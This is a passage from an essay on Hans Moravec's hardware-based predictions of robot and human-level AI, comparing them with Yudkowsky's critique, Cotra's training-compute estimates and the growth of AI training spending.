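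The order changed partly because the money came from elsewhere. Moravec expected sales of each generation of robots to pay for the next. Instead, AI companies developed language models for other uses, and robot makers are spending heavily before they have many customers. 华尔街见闻 reports that Figure has committed $3.5 billion worth of computing to training. Development has continued even though the first generation sold poorly, which would have stopped the sequence Moravec described.

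### Moravec's test of his own assumption

Moravec's 1999 test applies once robots have enough computing power to match the whole brain. If there is still some skill they cannot do, computing power was not enough. To tell whether the test applies yet, we need to know how fast robots' computers are.

Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, a computer designed to fit inside a robot, went on sale in August 2025. It has 14 ordinary processor cores that run at up to 2.6 billion cycles a second, and a graphics processor that Nvidia rates at about 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. It matches different animals in Moravec's comparison depending on what we count.

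| What we count | Approximate speed | Highest threshold it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions, one per core per cycle | 36,000 MIPS | Lizard (20,000 MIPS) |
| 32-bit arithmetic on the graphics processor | 8 million MIPS | Monkey (5 million MIPS) |
| 4-bit arithmetic on the graphics processor | 2 billion MIPS | Human (100 million MIPS) |

The rating in the last row is generous, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and the rating assumes that the chip can skip many zeros. But a robot does not have to carry its computer. The Cart had a radio link to a mainframe, and a modern robot can use a much faster machine in the same building. Computers were already near the human threshold by 2011. Moravec (2011), in *Watson and the future of AI*, discussed IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, which ran at 80 teraflops, or roughly 80 million MIPS.

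The lizard threshold gives a clearer result because it doesn't depend on graphics processors. In the 2008 version of *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec set the threshold at 20,000 MIPS and reported that a few high-end desktop computers had reached 50,000. Hardware fast enough for the first-generation robot was therefore on sale in 2008, but the robot has not arrived in the eighteen years since.

### Explanations for the missing robots

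One explanation is that the thresholds are wrong. They all rest on the retina conversion, which could easily be off by a factor of ten or more. If a lizard's brain really does the work of 2 million MIPS, robots have only recently had enough computing power to match it. The assumption could then still hold, but the forecast dates would be wrong because they came from the same conversion.

A lack of data explains more. In its test, Figure compared two networks with the same design and the same training for the three tasks. The one that had first learned from Index, Figure's large collection of recorded human behavior, succeeded 56 percent of the time, while the other succeeded 9 percent of the time. Both used the same robots and onboard computers, so faster hardware cannot account for the difference. When Physical Intelligence left some recordings from other robots out of π0.5's training data,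 success with unfamiliar objects fell from 94 percent to 49 or 31 percent, depending on which set was missing.

Data and computing are hard to separate here, as they were for image recognition. A network needs a great deal of computing to learn from a collection like Index, which grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second. Moravec's thresholds cover only the computer that controls the robot, so they leave out most of the computing needed for training.

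Hands and touch may also hold robots back, although Moravec wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that the body was not the obstacle, because good enough arms already existed. Remote operation can test this by putting a human brain in charge of a robot's body. When experienced operators first tried to fold T-shirts with the two-armed industrial robot, they did only about as well as π0.7, which succeeded 80 percent of the time. More brainpower alone would not have helped much on that job without practice, better hands or a sense of touch. For other jobs, the brain is clearly the weak part. 1X offers remote experts because people can do things with NEO's body that its software can't.

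The last explanation is that programmers need more time. That is reasonable, but it could excuse any failure, because Moravec's test has no deadline. We can still check whether robots are getting closer to the skills they lack, and for many of those skills they are. Figure's previous model needed data from a particular site before it could work there. The new model matched the previous one's success rate across 30 homes it had never seen, with half as much task data. 凤凰网 also reports that performance rose predictably as Figure added more recordings of people.

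So far no skill looks permanently out of reach, which is consistent with Moravec's assumption. His timetable also required useful robots to appear within a few years of sufficiently fast computers, but this did not happen at the lizard stage, the easiest of the four.

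## The dispute over dating machine minds by hardware

Critics of Moravec's method think nobody can predict delays like the one at the lizard stage, so no estimate of the brain's computing power can tell us when human-level machines will come. The inference they object to has three premises:

1. The brain does a measurable amount of useful computing.
2. Computers will do the same amount at an affordable price by a date that we can read off a price curve.
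3. The software will be ready by that date or soon after.

If all three are true, human-level machines will arrive soon after the hardware.

The predicted date depends most on the assumed delay between hardware and software. A tenfold error in the brain estimate or the price moves the date by only 3.3 doubling periods, but an error in the software delay has no such limit. Moravec assumed no delay in 1978, about eight years in 1988, and ten or more in 1999, and he had nothing as definite as the retina calculation to support these numbers. The delay could be negative if someone writes a program that needs less computing than a brain does.

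### Yudkowsky's case against the method

In his 2021 essay, Yudkowsky argued that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of knowledge. The computing available rises over time, while the computing required falls as researchers learn more. Human-level AI becomes possible when the two amounts meet. Moravec could plot the growth in available computing, but nobody knows how much computing a mind would require at the start or how fast that requirement falls.

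Yudkowsky thought the brain was almost useless for finding a point on the falling line. He argued that evolution and engineers use computing so differently that we can't infer what one needs from what the other needed. He compared computing with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that thinking machines will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We find that absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thought comparing their computing power would look just as absurd if we knew as much about how each of them computes.

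He also expected engineers to need less computing than the brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to recognize a face or catch a ball in about 100 successive steps, with billions of cells working at once. A chip can take billions of successive steps a second. It can do parallel jobs one after another, but adding slow processors doesn't speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the one before.

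The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the objection in *Biological Anchors* (2022) with an imaginary Victorian scientist who wants to know when ships will travel through space. The moon already travels through space, so he calculates when ships will be as big as the moon. He starts with the largest ship of 1858, assumes that ships double in length every 18 years, and gets 2052. His arithmetic is correct, but making ships bigger would not enable them to travel through space.

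Yudkowsky wrote that if enough computing made the rest easy, supercomputers should already match the agility and vision of spiders. The lizard-stage robots Moravec forecast have not appeared, which supports this argument.

Another of Yudkowsky's arguments works poorly against Moravec. He cites a rule from Charles Platt, who profiled Moravec in *Superhumanism*, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years in the future. Moravec's date stayed near 2040, so the wait shrank from fifty years in 1988 to 41 in 1999 and 32 in 2008. Under Platt's rule, his date would have moved twenty years later between 1988 and 2008. The rule is only roughly true of other forecasters. Alexander reports that when Matthew Barnett fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts, it matched the rule badly until he left out every date after 2100.

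### Replies from Christiano, Shulman and others

Christiano replied that anyone who claims a method never works needs to compare it with another method. In his view, forecasts like Moravec's had done fairly well by that standard. He thought Moravec's view looked more reasonable in hindsight than the view Yudkowsky held ten years after it. In 1999 Yudkowsky, then a teenager, had written that the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humanity was 2020. He quotes this forecast in his essay and calls it a mistake.

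The comparison favors Moravec, but it sets a low standard. His hardware estimates gave a good reason to reject the early optimism about 1-MIPS computers, and anyone who took them seriously in 1988 would have expected to wait decades for human-level robots. The estimates gave much less reason to choose 2040 over 2070.

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, defended the use of computing in forecasts in a different way. The computing that goes into AI has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. He would include computing, labor and time in a forecast, but focus mostly on computing because it has changed the most. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, asked whether a simple chatbot from the 1960s could then match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with enough computing. Mark Xu answered that each method improves with more computing only up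 to a point, and that new methods mainly raise that point.

Kosoy concluded from Xu's answer that if researchers always find a good method soon after the computing for it becomes available, the brain sets an upper limit on the computing needed for human-level AI. Researchers should match the brain by the time they have as much computing, or earlier if evolution used a poor method. But she pointed out that computers had already passed Moravec's estimate for the brain without producing human-level AI. Either researchers find methods more slowly than this reasoning assumes, or the estimate measures the wrong thing.

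### What argument alone can settle

Brain-equivalent hardware is not enough by itself, since a fast computer does nothing useful without the right program. It isn't always necessary either, since a chess program reached Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS. Yudkowsky is therefore right that Moravec's conclusion doesn't follow from the brain estimate and the price curve alone.

Computing power is a better guide to machine intelligence than energy use. A toaster uses far more than the human brain's 20 watts, but this brings it no closer to thinking. A chess program plays better with ten times the computing, and programs in many other fields also improve with more computing. However, this doesn't establish how much computing a mind needs.

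We can learn the length of the software delay only from past cases. It ranges from almost nothing for Moravec's room-mapping program to 15 years for AlexNet and at least 18 for the lizard-stage robot. Because the delays vary so much, adding a fixed ten years to a hardware date is little more than a guess.

### Cotra's estimate of training

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train a human-level program, whereas Moravec had estimated when people could afford a computer to run one. Today's programs get their abilities from training, so her method replaces part of the unknown software delay with the cost of training.

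Ajeya Cotra began with Carlsmith's brain estimate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and allowed ten times as much for an artificial system, or 10¹⁶. She converted this into a neural network with about 10¹⁵ adjustable numbers, some 10,000 times as many as in GPT-3, and estimated the computation needed to train it from measurements of smaller networks. The estimate depends heavily on the horizon, which is how long the system has to act before it finds out how well it did. For example, someone playing a slot machine finds out in a second, while the founder of a company may wait ten years. She also made three estimates that don't depend on the size of such a network.

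| Basis of the estimate | Total operations for training |
|---|---|
| Everything a brain computes while growing up (10¹⁵ a second for 10⁹ seconds) | 10²⁴ |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes | 10³⁰ |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours | 10³³ |
| Network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome holds, long horizon | 10³³ |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of years | 10³⁶ |
| Everything nervous systems computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ |

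A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so 10³³ operations would have cost $10 quadrillion, far more money than exists. Cotra expected the price of computing to halve about every 2.5 years, and better methods to halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years. If both halved every 2.5 years, the cost of training would fall about 65,000-fold in twenty years, to $150 billion in 2040. She thought someone might be willing to spend about $100 billion by then, so on this estimate training would become affordable soon after 2040. Her full model combined all six estimates with wide error ranges and gave a 10 percent chance of AI that transforms the economy by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

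Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with a different number, because the first human-level AI would probably come from a method nobody was using yet. He also tested her assumption of steady progress against the past. If methods had improved only about fiftyfold since 2006, researchers should be able to reproduce any AI result of 2021 with the techniques of 2006 and fifty times the computing. He did not believe they could. The objection is strong because networks with many layers barely worked in 2006, however much computing researchers used.

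*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that her combined estimate of the training requirement covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, a range too wide to reduce our uncertainty much.

### What happened to Cotra's forecast

Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a review by John Crox. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing. But she had expected better methods to raise training efficiency by about 30 percent a year, and Epoch AI's figures put the gain at 200 percent. The forecast implied that effective computing, which counts both more hardware and better methods, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

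This one error could explain most of the difference in dates. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations, so reaching 10³³ requires a ten-billionfold increase. Starting from 2020, that would take 18 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, but less than ten at 10.7-fold, giving a date of about 2030. Crox also got 2030 when he put the corrected figures into a later version of the model. Alexander notes that this matches what many people now expect, but agreement with other forecasts doesn't show that the date is right. The corrected growth rate is also uncertain, because the yearly gain from better methods is hard to measure.

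Yudkowsky had expected a new kind of AI to invalidate the calculation. Alexander thinks that none has appeared so far and that progress has been smooth enough to measure, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky was right that her dates were too late.

The argument resumed in December 2025, when Yudkowsky wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy had let bad forecasts, including Cotra's, guide its funding. One commenter said her approach was a bad way to forecast when AI would arrive, but better than all the others. He thought her dates were too late mainly because she had left out how much AI would speed up AI research. Another replied that even the best available argument should be given little weight if it is bad enough.

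They disagree mainly about how well nature's designs predict what engineers will achieve. Cotra's defender pointed to comparisons of natural and artificial systems in which the performance gap seemed roughly similar from one field to another. He conceded that the written evidence was only eight pages long and that he would want many more examples. More examples would allow a proper test of Yudkowsky's comparison with watts.

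### The $1,000 brain and the $20 million experiment

Cotra's forecast assumes that a company would pay billions of dollars to create one human-level program, whereas Moravec assumed that human-level AI would have to wait until a brain-equivalent computer cost about $1,000. A buyer with $1 billion can afford any given amount of computing 20 doublings before a buyer with $1,000. That is 20 years earlier if the computing a dollar buys doubles every year, and 40 years earlier if it doubles every two.

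David Villa questioned this assumption in the 1998 exchange with Hanson and others. He gave two reasons to spend $20 million on a supercomputer for AI. First, success would prove that machine intelligence is possible, which serious thinkers such as Roger Penrose doubted. Governments spent far more to decide between theories in particle physics. Second, if a $20 million machine came close to human intelligence, one costing $30 million or $40 million might exceed it and could help design cheaper and more powerful successors.

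Moravec answered that the project would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that too few people saw a need for it or believed it would pay off. He wrote that atomic physics had also seemed an odd interest until the atomic bomb. Governments had paid for ambitious AI projects in the 1960s, but the computers were too far short of the power needed for the money to help. He thought waiting was cheaper than a crash program. Ten times the money buys ten times the computing, but at one doubling a year, everyone gets the same improvement in a little over three years. He preferred "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". That is twenty years earlier than the date he published in 1999, so he may have been thinking of the hardware.

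Moravec was right about the funders of 1998, but the perceived need has since changed. According to Alexander, the most expensive training run when Cotra wrote her report was for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, at a little over $1 million. She forecast that a single run would reach $1 billion by 2025, which turned out to be close. Figure has committed $3.5 billion to training, more than the top of Moravec's "hundreds of millions", which would be about $2 billion in today's prices.

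None of these companies waited for a machine that could do everything a person can. Moravec expected commercial investment to far exceed any government program eventually, but he thought it would go into mass-market robots.

His reasoning went wrong because he compared one machine with one worker. A company can train a program once and copy it for everyone. If training costs $1 billion and the program has 100 million users, that is $10 per user. The $1,000 limit was too strict even for a machine that replaces a single worker. In his model for Hanson, Moravec put the cost of a researcher at $100,000 a year. A computer that did the same job for three years could cost up to $300,000, including upkeep, without costing more than the researcher. If computing power per dollar doubled every year, that computer would be affordable about eight years before one of equal power cost $1,000. The limit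 makes more sense for a household robot, which a family has to be able to afford.

Today, $20 million would be enough to run a brain-equivalent machine. At the average price of AI chips at the end of 2025, it would buy about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 18,000 times Moravec's estimate for the brain. Companies spend billions because training a program takes far more computing than running one copy of it.

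### Factory computers and trained copies

Yudkowsky wrote that in 1988 Moravec could not have known how much computing AI would later use for training. By 1998, however, Moravec had described the practice quite accurately, noting that programs that read text or understood speech already took months or years to train, and that every customer then received a fully trained copy. One example was Sphinx II, a speech recognizer from Carnegie Mellon trained on hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. His plan for robots followed the same pattern, using factory computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own.

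That ratio was about right for GPT-3. Alexander estimates that training it on the kind of computer that runs it would have taken tens to hundreds of years. The supercomputers that trained it took a few months, so they were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as powerful.

For robots the ratio may now be much higher. If Figure spent all of its $3.5 billion on chips at the average price of late 2025, the chips together would be about 600,000 times as fast as the Jetson Thor robot computer, both measured in 4-bit arithmetic. The true ratio must be lower, because the money must also cover servers and electricity and may be spread over several years. But even a tenth of 600,000 would be 60 times Moravec's figure.

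Cotra's larger estimates would require an even higher ratio. A factory computer 1,000 times as fast as her 10¹⁶ FLOP/s system would need about 3,000 years to perform 10³⁰ operations and about three million years to perform 10³³.

Moravec never added the factory computer to his forecast. At a thousand times his brain estimate, it would perform 10¹⁷ operations a second, a speed that the supercomputer Fugaku had passed by 2020. In a year, it would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times Cotra's estimate for a human childhood. If training runs grew 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's 10²³, the largest passed the larger figure in about 2023. These runs produced models that write fluently and, with later improvements, do original mathematics, but with the methods and data that companies had, a childhood's worth of computing did not produce a robot that can do a person's physical work.
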